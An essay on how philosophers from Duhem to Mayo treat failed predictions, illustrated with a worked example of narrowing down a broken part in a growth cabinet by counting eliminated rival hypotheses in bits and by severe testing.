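# How explaining a failed test rules out rival hypotheses

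## What a failed prediction refutes, and what it leaves open

Scientists test a hypothesis by working out what they should observe if it is true, and then looking. A prediction fails when they observe something other than what the hypothesis, together with everything else they took for granted, led them to expect. Philosophers of science have long asked what such a failure proves and how anyone finds out what went wrong. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the problem its classic statement in the 1900s. The Austrian-born philosopher Karl Popper put failed predictions at the centre of an account of science in 1934, and in 1951 the American philosopher W. V. Quine extended Duhem's point to all human knowledge. The same problem arises outside philosophy whenever a machine or a treatment does not do what people expected.

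A commuter believes that the number 12 bus leaves her stop at 8:10 on weekdays. She arrives at 8:05 by her watch, waits until 8:20 and sees no bus. At least one of her beliefs was false. Perhaps she has the timetable wrong. But her watch may be slow, in which case the bus could have left before she arrived. Today may be a public holiday, roadworks may have moved the stop round the corner, or the bus may have broken down. Each of these is a rival to the timetable hypothesis, meaning that it would also explain why she saw no bus. She can't tell which explanation is right from the bus's absence alone.

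### Why a failure counts for more than a success

Leave the watch and the roadworks aside for a moment. Write H for the hypothesis that the bus leaves at 8:10, and O for the observation that a bus turns up while she waits. Her reasoning then runs:

If H, then O. Not O. Therefore, not H.

Logicians call this form *modus tollens*. It is valid, which means that the conclusion cannot be false if both premises are true. Now suppose that the bus does come at 8:10, and that she reasons the other way:

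If H, then O. O. Therefore, H.

This is a fallacy. The bus in front of her may be the 7:50 running twenty minutes late, on a line with no 8:10 departure. In that case both premises are true and the conclusion is false. More successful predictions would not make the argument valid. Popper, in *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, uses the stock example that no number of observed white swans entitles people to conclude that all swans are white. Observing one black swan would refute that conclusion.

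Popper built a philosophy of science on this asymmetry in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, which appeared in Vienna in the autumn of 1934 and in English in 1959. On his view, scientists guess a theory, deduce predictions from it, and try to find one that fails, rather than establishing the theory by collecting favourable cases. A theory belongs to empirical science only if it is falsifiable. As the chapters reprinted in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* define the word, a theory is falsifiable if it contradicts at least one conceivable report of a particular observed fact. The reports it contradicts are its "potential falsifiers". Someone who asserts the theory asserts that all of these are false, and makes no claim about whether the other reports are true.

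Popper's contrast between Einstein and Freud made the idea famous. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* recounts that the young Popper was struck by Arthur Eddington's 1919 eclipse observations, which measured how far starlight shifts as it passes the sun. Einstein's and Newton's theories predicted different shifts, so at least one of them had to be wrong. Popper found no comparable risk in psychoanalysis, because no behaviour would have counted against it. An analyst could cite repression to explain why one man pushes a child into the water to drown it, and sublimation to explain why another jumps in to save the child.

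A falsifiable theory need not be false, and Popper was more careful about calling one falsified than his reputation suggests. He required a reproducible effect, described by a low-level hypothesis that had itself passed tests, rather than a few stray observations. Even then the refutation was tentative. He wrote that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because a defender can always say that the results are unreliable or that the discrepancy will disappear as understanding improves.

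Popper called a theory "corroborated" if it had stood up to serious tests so far. He denied that passing tests makes a theory true or even probable. Any principle that allowed the step from past successes to probable truth would need its own justification, which would need another, without end. Many people will find this hard to accept, since a month of punctual buses seems to give the commuter some reason to expect one tomorrow. But the asymmetry between success and failure does not depend on Popper's view of probability. Even if successes raise a theory's probability, they never prove it, whereas a failed prediction does refute it, provided "if H, then O" is true.

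### Duhem's objection

The trouble lies in "if H, then O". The commuter's belief about the timetable does not imply, taken alone, that she will see a bus. She also needs her watch to be right (A1), the day to be an ordinary weekday (A2), the stop to be in use (A3) and the bus to be in running order (A4). Philosophers call these auxiliary assumptions: anything other than the tested hypothesis that someone needs in order to derive the prediction. With n of them, the inference becomes:

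If a hypothesis H and auxiliary assumptions A1, A2, …, An together imply a prediction O, and O is false, then at least one of H, A1, A2, …, An is false.

This is *modus tollens* again and just as valid, but the conclusion is much weaker. Five statements, each true or false, can combine in 32 ways. The missing bus rules out only the combination in which all five are true. Of the 31 that remain, 15 have the bus leaving at 8:10, as she thought. The 31 combinations are not equally likely, but she can't tell from this inference which are more likely.

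*Karl Popper on logic of falsification*, by the blogger Matt (2010), reproduces a passage from Popper's book on what a failed prediction refutes. Popper writes t for the whole system of theories and initial conditions and p for the prediction, and gives the inference as ((t → p) · ~p) → ~t. The failure therefore refutes the system as a whole. Popper adds that it does not single out any one statement in the system, and that it spares only the parts on which the prediction did not depend.

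Duhem had argued the point at length almost thirty years before, using cases that physicists regarded as decisive. In one of them, from his *Physical Theory and Experiment*, the physicist Otto Wiener set out to refute F. E. Neumann's claim that the vibrations of polarized light run parallel to what opticians call the plane of polarization. Wiener worked out that if Neumann was right, a suitably polarized beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce alternating light and dark bands. The bands did not appear, and he concluded that Neumann was wrong. Duhem pointed out that Wiener had also assumed, among other things, that light consists of vibrations at right angles to the ray, that the mean kinetic energy of those vibrations measures the brightness, and that the blackening of a photographic plate tracks the brightness. Rejecting one of these assumptions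 instead of Neumann's claim was more than a logical possibility, because the mathematician Henri Poincaré had shown that the claim agrees with Wiener's result if brightness is measured by the mean potential energy.

Duhem's better-known example is Léon Foucault's measurement of the speed of light in water. Newton's followers held that light consists of tiny projectiles, and their optics implied that it travels faster in water than in air. The wave theory implied the reverse. Foucault found that light is slower in water, and François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, considered the matter settled. Duhem disagreed for two reasons. First, the result refuted Newton's system of optics as a whole, including its assumptions about the forces that water exerts on the projectiles. Physicists could probably have built a different projectile theory that fitted the result, had they tried. Second,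 refuting the projectile theory would prove the wave theory only if there were no other possibilities. James Clerk Maxwell later described light as a periodic electrical disturbance, which neither side had considered. A physicist, Duhem wrote, "is never sure he has exhausted all the imaginable assumptions". Eliminating known rivals therefore cannot rule out an explanation that nobody has thought of yet.

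Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who cannot dissect the patient and has to infer where the illness is from symptoms that affect the whole body. A watchmaker, by contrast, can take a stopped watch apart and inspect the wheels one at a time. The comparison with a doctor suits the theories Duhem had in mind, but it fits the commuter less well, since she can check her watch against her phone without waiting for another bus.

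### How far the problem reaches

Duhem confined his thesis to physics. A physiologist who thinks that the front roots of the spinal nerves control movement and the back roots carry sensation can cut a front root and see whether the limb loses movement but keeps sensation. Duhem thought that this observation doesn't presuppose the theory under test, though he added that a physiologist who uses a thermometer or a galvanometer assumes a good deal of physics.

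Gillies (1995), in *The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis*, thinks Duhem was right to limit his thesis but drew the limit in the wrong place. Some laws of physics can be tested more or less on their own. If enough observed positions of a planet do not lie on an ellipse with the sun at one focus, Kepler's first law is false (though plotting the positions still relies on a telescope, and so on some optics). By contrast, Newton's first law of motion states that a body keeps its velocity unless a force acts on it, so anyone who sees a body speed up can suppose that an undetected force is acting on it. Gillies expects to find hypotheses like Newton's in chemistry and physiology too.

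Quine recognised no such limit. He argued in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951) that statements about the world face experience "not individually but only as a corporate body", and that this body is the whole of science. In his view, anyone can keep any statement by making drastic enough changes elsewhere, if necessary by pleading hallucination or amending the laws of logic, and no statement is safe from revision. Quine accepted that people usually prefer to disturb their other beliefs as little as possible. Someone who walks down Elm Street and finds no brick houses therefore gives up the belief that there are brick houses there, but in Quine's view logic does not require that choice.

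The two theses often share one name, but the difference matters to anyone trying to trace a fault, because an investigator who had to suspect all of science would never begin. Gillies points out that astronomers who calculate an orbit do not assume that bees collect nectar to make honey, so a wrong orbit gives them no reason to look into bees. Quine himself later called the early version of his thesis "needlessly strong" and spoke of clusters of sentences just big enough to imply something observable. Scholars dispute whether he had changed his mind, and Verhaegh argues in *Quine's 'Needlessly Strong' Holism* that only the emphasis changed. On either reading, investigators in practice face Duhem's problem, which is that the list of assumptions that could be at fault is finite but nobody can be sure it is complete.

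A failed prediction shows that at least one of H and the auxiliary assumptions is false, but it does not follow that H can be kept. To keep H, an investigator must replace some auxiliary assumption with one that, combined with H, implies the observed result. Adolf Grünbaum objected in 1962 that nothing guarantees such a replacement exists, unless one is free to change the meanings of words. Quine replied by letter that the thesis, as he had used it, was "probably trivial". Joy (1979), in *Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses*, argues that Duhem never claimed that one could always save any hypothesis.

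Grünbaum's point distinguishes withdrawing an assumption after a failure from explaining the failure. Withdrawing an assumption removes the contradiction but leaves the result unaccounted for. Explaining the failure means stating what went wrong and how it produced the observed result. "My watch must be wrong" withdraws an assumption but does not yet explain the failure, because a watch two minutes slow would still have got the commuter to the stop in time. "My watch is twenty minutes slow, so I arrived at 8:25 and the bus had left a quarter of an hour before" also explains the failure.

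### Popper's reply, and what it leaves unsolved

Popper responded to the objection as raised by conventionalists, philosophers who regarded the basic laws of physics as conventions that no experiment could overturn. He called their objections logically "incontestable" but proposed that scientists decide to follow certain rules of method. The supreme rule is that no other rule may shield a statement from falsification. A new auxiliary assumption is acceptable only if it makes the system more testable, so that more possible observations would contradict it. This excludes ad hoc changes, which save a hypothesis but have no testable consequences of their own. Popper also forbade unannounced changes to the meaning of a term and required counter-experiments before anyone could dismiss a repeatable experiment. He did allow scientists to dismiss a single measurement as an error if nobody could repeat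 it.

Applying the rules takes judgement, as Popper found. His example of a bad auxiliary assumption was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that moving bodies contract slightly, which would explain why Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's measurements of light had failed to detect the earth's motion. Popper wrote that the proposal had no falsifiable consequences. Grünbaum pointed out that this was a mistake, and Popper conceded in a later footnote that the proposal was merely less testable than Einstein's theory.

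Crease, in *Finding the flaw in falsifiability*, makes a different objection, using a case from 1925. The physicist Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson–Morley experiment, found a small difference in the speed of light, and told the American Physical Society that he had refuted Einstein. His audience kept the theory. Hundreds of other experiments agreed with Michelson and Morley, and Crease thinks it would have been irrational to give up relativity because of one that did not. That is surely right, but it counts mainly against a crude version of falsification, because Popper had required a reproducible effect. The case also raises another problem for Popper, because the physicists decided that the fault lay in Miller's experiment before they could say what the fault was, and Popper had given them no rule for looking there.

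Yudkowsky (2007), in *I Defy the Data!*, suggests that scientists who keep a theory after a failed test should say so openly, admit that the result contradicts it, and ask for someone to repeat the experiment. He allows this response to one experiment but not to several. Popper would have liked that it leaves the theory open to refutation, but it does not show where the error lies.

Popper's rules separate acceptable repairs from evasive ones but give no way to choose among the acceptable ones. The commuter can blame her watch, the calendar or the roadworks, and all three are acceptable because she can check each one. In 1963 Popper added that the past successes of theories help scientists attribute a refutation to a definite part of the system, presumably by making them less suspicious of the parts that have done well. This habit is sensible, but it can mislead. Duhem observed that for thousands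 of years nothing in optics seemed more certain than that light travels in straight lines, and physicists attributed the fringes Francesco Grimaldi had seen at the edges of shadows to some cause of error. Optics advanced when they stopped blaming error and gave up the principle that light travels in straight lines.

Duhem's answer was that physicists decide which hypothesis to give up by "good sense", which logic does not supply. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light for years by adding one correction after another, then gave it up after Foucault's measurement, although logic did not compel him to. Gillies accepts this as a description but calls it the start of a problem more than a solution. He also notes that Duhem seems to have had little good sense himself, since he rejected atoms, Maxwell's electrodynamics and Einstein's relativity.

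Elliott Sober, whose argument Verhaegh reports, gives the example of a woman who doubts the result of her pregnancy test. She may reasonably wonder whether it is a false positive, but she has no reason to revise her opinion of the kit's reliability, because a single result does not bear on that. She would need a different experiment to find out how reliable the kit is. Verhaegh replies on Quine's behalf that she could revise that opinion without contradicting herself. That is true, but in practice investigators do as Sober describes and test the auxiliary assumption separately, by means that do not depend on the hypothesis in dispute. The second test has auxiliary assumptions too (the commuter has to trust her phone), but they are different ones, so a single error is less likely to affect both tests.

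In *The Iron Rule of Explanation*, Strevens uses two invented physicists of the 1830s to show how such a dispute can continue. Capulet thinks heat is a fluid, and Montague thinks it is motion that can cross empty space as rays. They agree to test this by placing a pane of glass in the path of heat travelling through a vacuum. If the heat arrives without delay, Capulet can say that glass is porous to the fluid, in which case a thick enough stack of panes should slow it. If the glass delays the heat, Montague can say that glass blocks heat rays, in which case some other material should let them through. Whoever loses can always change an auxiliary assumption, and each change leads to a new test that both accept as relevant.

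Strevens's physicists could carry on like this indefinitely, but real investigators usually stop and announce that they have found the fault, and sometimes they are right. For some failures in physics, astronomy and work on AI systems, the investigators left a record of what they suspected and what they checked. We can use these records to ask what justified them in placing the blame where they did, and whether a more precise account of the failure ruled out more rival accounts.

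## How a precise explanation of a failure rules out rivals

To compare explanations of a failure, we need a way to count the rival hypotheses each one rules out. The counting is easiest to follow in an invented case with only a few suspects.

A grower raises lettuce seedlings in a cabinet with four shelves. Each shelf has its own lamp, water pump, heater and fan, and the seedlings on a shelf die if any one of the four stops working. Earlier crops weighed 800 grams after three weeks, so he expected the same from this one, but it weighs 600. The missing 200 grams is one shelf's worth of lettuce, but he can't tell which shelf failed because his assistant tipped the whole crop into one bag and washed the trays. He assumes that exactly one of the cabinet's 16 parts broke, and he has no reason to suspect any part more than another.

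### Counting the suspects

"Something broke" is compatible with all 16 suspects. "A lamp broke" is compatible with four of them, and "the lamp on shelf 3 broke" with only one. These explanations differ in precision, which is how narrowly an explanation limits what people should observe, such as the size of an effect, its direction, its timing or its place. A simple measure of what an explanation excludes is

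elimination in bits = log2(suspects before ÷ suspects after).

One bit means that the number of suspects has halved. If "something broke" is right, the grower still has 16 suspects, which is 0 bits. "A lamp broke" would take him from 16 to 4, or 2 bits, and "the lamp on shelf 3 broke" from 16 to 1, or 4 bits. We use a logarithm so that successive steps add up. Going from 16 to 4 and then from 4 to 1 gives 2 + 2 = 4 bits.

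These figures describe what each explanation rules out if it is right. Proposing that the lamp on shelf 3 broke still leaves the grower with 16 suspect parts. The number falls only when he switches on that lamp and sees that it stays dark, as the explanation predicts. Even then, the dark lamp rules out the other 15 parts only because he assumed that exactly one part broke.

If the lamp lights up, his precise guess was wrong and he has ruled out one of the 16 parts. That leaves 15 parts that could be the broken one, so he has gained log2(16/15), or about 0.09 bits. He would have learned more from a wrong guess that "a lamp broke", which would have left 12 parts and gained him 0.42 bits.

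A count in bits is meaningful only relative to a list. If the grower also wanted to know which of the 21 days the part broke on, his list would have 336 entries, and "the lamp on shelf 3 broke on day 9" would provide 8.4 bits. "A lamp broke" would still provide 2 bits, because it excludes three quarters of either list.

An explanation that predicts a precise quantity can exclude many possible measurements without excluding many rivals. The grower's scales can distinguish a loss of 200 grams from one of 180 or 220, so he suspected a single shelf rather than, say, weak fertiliser, which would have stunted the plants on all four shelves and removed exactly a quarter of the crop only by luck. But weighing the crop more accurately would not help him choose among the 16 parts, because a fault in any of them would cause the same loss. The same problem arises with the Rydberg constant, a number that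 fixes the colours of light that hydrogen gives off. Niels Bohr's early model of the atom and Erwin Schrödinger's later theory imply the same value for it, so nobody can decide between them by measuring it to more decimal places. To exclude a rival, an investigator needs a discriminating test, one whose result should differ depending on which explanation is true.

### Which test to run first

The cabinet has a self-test. The grower selects any set of parts, and the cabinet reports whether the set contains a broken one, without showing which. He could select the lamp on shelf 3 and hope to be lucky. To see whether that is wise, suppose that there are N suspects and that he selects k of them. The chance that the broken part is in his set is k/N, and in that case k suspects remain. Otherwise N − k remain, and the chance of that is (N − k)/N. On average, then, the test leaves

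(k² + (N − k)²) / N

suspects. Now write k as N/2 + d, so that d is the distance from an even split. The two squares add up to N²/2 + 2d², and the average becomes N/2 + 2d²/N. Since d² can't be negative, the average is smallest when d is zero, which is to say when the test divides the suspects into equal halves. For the 16 parts it comes to 8 + d²/8.

| Parts selected | Suspects left if the cabinet reports a fault | Suspects left if it reports none | Average left |
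|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp on shelf 3 | 1 (4 bits) | 15 (0.09 bits) | 14.1 |
| All four lamps | 4 (2 bits) | 12 (0.42 bits) | 10 |
| Everything on shelves 1 and 2 | 8 (1 bit) | 8 (1 bit) | 8 |

By halving the remaining parts each time, the grower always finds the faulty one in four tests. Trying them one by one takes about eight tests on average and may take 15. This comparison assumes that all parts are equally likely to fail and all tests take equally long. If heaters break far more often than fans, he should split the parts into two groups that are equally likely to contain the fault, even if the groups differ in size. If some tests are much quicker than others, he might as well begin with a quick one, such as taking a second to look through the glass door and see whether any lamp is out.

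A precise explanation therefore rules out the most rivals once it has passed its test, but an investigator usually does better to start with broad questions and become more precise as the list of rivals shortens.

### Tests that can be wrong

Now suppose the self-test is unreliable. It detects 90% of faults and gives a false alarm for 10% of the sets in which every part works. The grower selects the lamp on shelf 3, and the cabinet reports a fault.

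Among 1,600 growers in his position, each of the 16 faults would affect a different 100. Of the 100 whose shelf 3 lamp is broken, 90 would get a report of a fault. Of the other 1,500, 150 would get a false alarm. The report would therefore be true for 90 of the 240 growers who get it, so the probability that the lamp is broken has risen from 1/16, or 6.25%, to 90/240, or 37.5%. A broken lamp is now the most likely fault, but the lamp is still more likely to be working than not.

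He runs the test again. Of the 90 true reports, 81 recur, and of the 150 false alarms, 15 do. The probability that the lamp is broken is now 81/96, or about 84%. This calculation uses Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. Each report of a fault is nine times as likely if the lamp is broken as if it works, so each multiplies the odds that it is broken by nine, from 1:15 to 9:15 and then to 81:15.

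The other 15 parts are all still possible, sharing the remaining 16% at about 1% each. When evidence is noisy, eliminating a part can only mean making it this unlikely. The grower can still measure progress in bits by comparing probabilities instead of counting suspects. After one report, the lamp's probability is 6 times its starting value (2.6 bits), and after two it is 13.5 times (3.75 bits), close to the 4 bits a perfect test would give.

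The second calculation assumes that the two errors are independent. If a loose wire to the lamp on shelf 3 sets off the alarm every time, repeating the test leaves the probability at 37.5%. A different kind of test, such as looking at the lamp, would be more useful than repeating the same one.

A report of no fault would also have been informative. Because the test misses only one fault in ten, it would have reduced the probability of a lamp fault from 6.25% to 0.7%. The philosopher Deborah Mayo (2004) argues more generally that failing to detect an error is a good indication that the error is absent if the test would very probably have detected it. A glance at the cabinet from across the room doesn't meet this condition, so a grower who notices nothing wrong that way has ruled out very little.

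### Content and improbability

A more precise explanation is less probable before any test, a point Popper made central to his account of science. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* he held that a statement has more content the more possible observations it forbids, and that its logical probability falls as its content rises. In the cabinet example, the grower's assumptions make "something broke" certain before any test, while "a lamp broke" has a probability of 1/4 and "the lamp on shelf 3 broke" one of 1/16. If the grower wanted only to be right, he would say just that something broke. The 0, 2 and 4 bits are these probabilities on a logarithmic scale.

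Popper concluded that scientists aim for theories with high content, which are improbable, rather than for probable ones. This fits the grower, who can't repair the cabinet with an explanation that is certain but tells him nothing. Once he has tested the lamp, though, he surely wants to know the probability that it is broken, which is 84%. Popper would not have accepted that figure as a measure of corroboration. He offered his own formulas for that, but Mayo (2025) recounts in *Severe Testing* that he warned they mean nothing unless they also reflect how stringently someone has tried to show that the theory is false.

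### Explanations that are hard to vary

The count treats each explanation as fixed. Suppose the grower says a gremlin got into the cabinet and broke the lamp on shelf 3. This explanation is as precise as the earlier one and apparently worth 4 bits. But when he tests the lamp and finds that it works, he decides the gremlin must have broken the pump instead.

The physicist David Deutsch, in his 2009 talk *A new way to explain explanation*, calls such explanations easy to vary. His example is the Greek myth that winter comes because Demeter, the goddess of the earth, grieves each year while her daughter Persephone is in the underworld. The myth is testable because it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, which anyone who visited Australia in January could have refuted. But the Greeks could then have said that Demeter drives the warmth away from herself and into the other hemisphere.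 They could also have replaced the marriage contract that makes Persephone return with an escape and a yearly act of revenge, and the myth would have explained the seasons equally well. The modern explanation is that the earth's axis is tilted, so each hemisphere leans towards the sun for half the year. Deutsch points out that if travellers had found that both hemispheres have summer together, no small change to this explanation could have made the tilt produce that result.

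We can account for this by counting the suspects left by every version of the explanation that its defender would accept. The gremlin can break any part, so that explanation leaves all 16 suspects, however precisely the grower describes the latest visit. The broken-lamp explanation has no other version. Adding that the gremlin is green and left-handed makes the grower's story more specific, but the detail doesn't count under this rule because it doesn't limit what he might see in the cabinet.

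In the comments on LessWrong's *David Deutsch: A new way to explain explanation*, one person thought "hard to vary" meant nothing more than free of unnecessary detail. Another replied that "everyone just acts in his own interest" has no unnecessary detail. The reply seems right, because a defender of that claim can find a selfish motive for any act, so a short explanation can be as easy to vary as a long one.

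Deutsch gives no scale for measuring how hard an explanation is to vary. Deutsch (2015), *The Logic of Experimental Tests, Particularly of Everettian Quantum Theory*, calls an explanation bad to the extent that it does not account for what it should explain, conflicts with other good explanations, or could easily be adapted to account for anything. People have to judge each of these. A hard-to-vary explanation can also be false. For example, "the lamp on shelf 3 broke" is hard to vary, but before any test it is false 15 times out of 16. Deutsch accepts that a good explanation can be less true than a bad one. He also rejects using probabilities to assess theories, and holds that an experiment cannot refute an explanation until someone has a good rival to it.

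### Severe tests

The explanation "the lamp on shelf 3 broke" implies that the crop will weigh 600 grams, and it does. The explanation passes this test, but the test is worthless because the crop would have weighed the same if any of the other 15 parts had failed. The test is not severe in Mayo's sense. She holds that data support a hypothesis only if they agree with it and if, with high probability, the hypothesis would not have passed so well had it been false.

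The unreliable self-test comes much closer to this. If the lamp on shelf 3 were working, the cabinet would report a fault only 10% of the time. So when it does report one, the explanation that the lamp is broken has passed a test it would have had a 90% chance of failing if it were false. Yet after one report the probability that the lamp is broken is only 37.5%. Severity measures how well the test probed the claim, regardless of how many other suspects there were. Mayo, in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), stresses that a claim can be probable and still be "terribly tested" by the data. For example, "the lamp on shelf 3 is fine" has a probability of 94% before the grower has tested anything. He needs the probability to decide whether to buy a new lamp, and the severity to judge whether he has done any real testing.

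Severity also depends on how the grower reached his explanation. Suppose he runs the unreliable self-test on all 16 parts, one at a time, and tells a colleague only about the part that failed. The chance that at least one of the 15 working parts sets off a false alarm is 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or about 79%, so he would probably have found a part to blame even if it was the wrong one. A colleague who hears only about a single test with a 10% false alarm rate will greatly overestimate how well the result supports his explanation.

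An extreme form of this fault is an explanation constructed to fit the result. Mayo quotes the statistician George Barnard's remark that for any hypothesis there is always the rival "that things just had to turn out the way they actually did". That rival is perfectly precise and fits the data perfectly, but it could not have failed, because whoever proposed it had already seen the result. So an explanation's precision counts in its favour only when it rules out possible results among observations that its author did not use to construct it. The grower used the weight of the crop to draw up his list, so he needs to look at something other than the weight.

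### From multiple hypotheses to strong inference

An investigator who understands all of this can still become attached to the first explanation that comes to mind. The American geologist T. C. Chamberlin described how this happens in *The Method of Multiple Working Hypotheses*, first published in 1890. The investigator holds an early explanation tentatively at first, but grows fond of it, as a parent does of a child, and begins to notice the facts that suit it and neglect the others. In time it becomes what Chamberlin called a ruling theory, and the investigator uses it to guide the investigation instead of testing it. Chamberlin thought that treating an explanation as only a working hypothesis helped but did not solve the problem, because people grow fond of working hypotheses too.

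Chamberlin's remedy was to work with several hypotheses at once. The investigator first tries to think of every reasonable explanation and works out how to test each, so that affection for one is less likely to prevail. A grower whose lamp failed last winter will think of lamps first. If he writes down all 16 parts before he opens the cabinet, he is more likely to notice that nothing so far points to a lamp. Chamberlin thought the method also helps because several causes may have acted together. In his view, rivers, glaciers and a sagging of the earth's crust had all helped to form the basins of the Great Lakes, and geologists who championed one of the three were each partly right. (The grower has assumed that only one part is broken. If he allowed for two broken parts as well as one, his list would grow from 16 entries to 136.) Chamberlin admitted that the method has drawbacks. Nobody can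 put several lines of thought into words at once, and students prefer a single explanation, such as that glaciers dug the lakes.

Chamberlin told investigators to keep several hypotheses but gave no fixed procedure for getting rid of them. In 1964 the biophysicist John Platt supplied one in the journal *Science* and called it strong inference. It has four steps:

1. Devise several hypotheses that could explain the result.
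2. Devise an experiment with different possible outcomes, each of which would exclude at least one of the hypotheses.
3. Carry out the experiment carefully enough to get a clear result.
4. Divide what survives into narrower hypotheses and begin again.

The grower's method of halving is strong inference with the best possible choice at the second step. Once he has narrowed the fault to the lamp on shelf 3, the fourth step is to ask whether the bulb, the cable or the timer has failed. Chemists used a test of this kind on benzene, whose molecule is a ring of six carbon atoms. If single and double bonds alternate in fixed positions around the ring, there should be five different compounds with the same two unlike groups attached. If all the bonds are alike, there should be three. Chemists found three, which ruled out fixed alternating bonds without any precise measurement.

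Platt believed that no method of exploring the unknown was faster than strong inference, and that molecular biology and high-energy physics were advancing quickly because their practitioners used it systematically. Many scientists have found his article inspiring. The biologist Douglas Fudge writes in *Fifty years of J. R. Platt's strong inference* that he gives it to every new member of his laboratory. He teaches an extra step between Platt's first and second, in which students list what each hypothesis predicts and ask whether the hypothesis could survive if the prediction failed. If it could, he considers the prediction hardly worth testing. Fudge adds that the method works only if the right answer is one of a handful of reasonable explanations.

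### The case against strong inference

The psychologists O'Donohue and Buchanan (2001), in *The Weakness of Strong Inference*, made eight criticisms of Platt, several of them about history. They argue that Platt never showed that successful sciences use strong inference more than others, that closer accounts of some of his examples do not support his reading, and that scientists have made important advances in other ways. If they are right, Platt was wrong about why some fields move quickly, but the arithmetic of halving still holds. Davis (2006), in *Strong Inference*, thinks both admirers and critics took Platt too seriously, and regards the article as more an inspirational tract than a formal method.

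The reading list *Philosophy of science* summarises other criticisms, which are of the method itself. Platt begins with hypotheses, but people often need to do a good deal of research before they can state a problem precisely enough to form any. "What causes depression?" is too vague to generate a list like the grower's. The critics also raise Duhem's problem, which arose even over benzene. August Kekulé had proposed that benzene's single and double bonds alternate. In 1872 he suggested that they keep changing places, so that compounds which should have been different would look the same. An experiment can also mislead everyone until a background theory changes. People once dropped a stone from a tower, saw it land at the foot, and concluded that the earth could not be moving. The result was accurate, but they did not yet understand that the stone shares the tower's motion.

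McDonald (1992), in *Is strong inference really superior to simple inference?*, disputes the claim that testing several hypotheses together is better than testing one. He reviews an experiment in which people who ran strong tests were much less likely to discover the truth, or come close to it, than people who tested a single false hypothesis. This surprising result could occur when all the hypotheses being compared are false. Suppose the grower has thought only of lamps and pumps, but the fault is in a fan. If he runs a test to decide between lamps and pumps, one may come out ahead and seem to be the cause. If he tests only the idea that a lamp broke, he finds that it is wrong and has to look for another explanation.

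McDonald does not deny that a test must be able to refute something, but he concludes that nobody can rank the two strategies in general. Their success depends on how the truth relates to the explanations people think of most easily, which investigators cannot know in advance. He is probably right in general, but an investigator often knows something about the particular case. The grower, for example, has the cabinet's parts list, which is a better guide to what can break than the first explanation he thought of.

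### A suspect missing from the list

The critics' most serious objection is that nobody can list every alternative. Suppose all 16 of the grower's parts worked, but he sowed four packets of seed, one on each shelf, and the seeds in one packet were dead. A quarter of the crop never came up, and the rest weighed 600 grams.

The grower doesn't know this, and he uses a self-test that never errs. He first selects shelves 1 and 2. The cabinet reports no fault, so he concludes that the fault is on shelf 3 or 4. He then selects shelf 3, and the cabinet again reports no fault, so he concludes that the fault is on shelf 4. There he tests the lamp and pump together, then the heater, and neither test finds a fault. Only the fan on shelf 4 remains, so he orders a new one. Four tests have narrowed 16 suspect parts to 1, a gain of 4 bits. Every test result was correct, but his explanation is precise and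 false, and he never tested the fan.

If the grower had included dead seeds as a 17th suspect, he would have finished with two suspects instead of one, and the count would have been log2(17/2), or 3.1 bits. The loss of 0.9 bits understates the damage if the missing suspect was a likely one. Suppose that dead seeds were as probable at the start as all 16 broken parts combined. After the four tests, the probability that the fan is broken is 1 in 17, or about 6%, although the grower believes he has proved that it is broken.

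The philosopher P. Kyle Stanford turned Duhem's worry about unimagined alternatives into an argument from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). He argued that scientists have repeatedly settled on a theory because it beat every rival they could think of, even though their evidence fitted equally well with a theory that only later scientists thought of and came to accept. Charles Darwin, for example, supposed that the body's organs shed particles that collect in the reproductive cells and pass on the parents' traits. In Stanford's account, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both develop from the same inherited material. Stanford calls such possibilities unconceived alternatives, and infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too. His argument is strongest for theories about remote matters, such as heredity in Darwin's time. It has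 less force for a machine that people designed and can take apart, though the dead seeds show that the cause of a failure may lie outside the machine.

The blogger Turner (2012) summarises a related objection from Bas van Fraassen, that if every explanation on the list is bad, the best of them is still bad. Turner also reports the philosopher Marcel Weber's view that experiments select the hypothesis that agrees best with the evidence, rather than refuting the others by contradiction. This view may answer Duhem's complaint that logic alone never settles the matter, but it doesn't answer van Fraassen's objection, because an experiment would still select a hypothesis from a bad list.

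*Philosophy of science* replies that the endless supply of alternatives is no cause for worry, because science needs a good hypothesis rather than the final truth, and can improve on it later. That is reasonable for a theory that people will go on refining, but less reassuring to someone tracing a fault. If the grower's seeds are dead, replacing the fan won't help, though he would find that out when he sowed the same batch again and the next crop came up short.

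The grower could find out sooner by testing the fan. Mayo's account explains why this one extra test is worth so much. She warns against taking data as good evidence for a hypothesis merely because a rival does much worse, when the two do not cover all the possibilities. In her example, a single white swan refutes "all swans are black", so "90% of swans are white" wins the comparison by an infinite margin, although one swan is hardly a test of the 90% figure. The grower's case for a broken fan has the same weakness, because it rests on ruling out 15 rivals. "The fan is broken" and "the fan is not broken" do cover all the possibilities, including those he has not thought of. If he switches on the fan and it runs, he has ruled out every part in the cabinet and knows that his list was incomplete.

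An explanation that has passed its own test is therefore much less vulnerable to unlisted rivals than one that merely remains after the others are ruled out. For example, two reports from the unreliable self-test gave an 84% probability that the lamp on shelf 3 was at fault. If dead seeds had been as probable at the start as all the parts together, the figure would have been 72%. The fan's probability fell much further, from apparent certainty to 6%. The lamp's fell less because two false alarms in a row are unlikely with a working lamp, whatever else may have gone wrong. This reasoning fails only if the unlisted cause also sets off the alarm, as damp in the wiring might.

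An experimenter can know that they have overlooked a cause without knowing what it is. *You Are Not Measuring What You Think You Are Measuring* recommends measuring many things at once, because a yes/no experiment yields at most one bit and often measures something other than what the experimenter intended. It retells Richard Feynman's story about a man who wanted rats to go to the third door along from wherever he let them in. The rats kept going to the door where they had last found food. He painted the doors alike, changed the smells and covered the corridor so that the rats could not see the room, but they still recognized the door. He had eliminated every cue he could think of, so he knew there was another. He finally discovered that it was the sound of the floor under their feet, and when he laid the corridor in sand, they could no longer tell which door it was.

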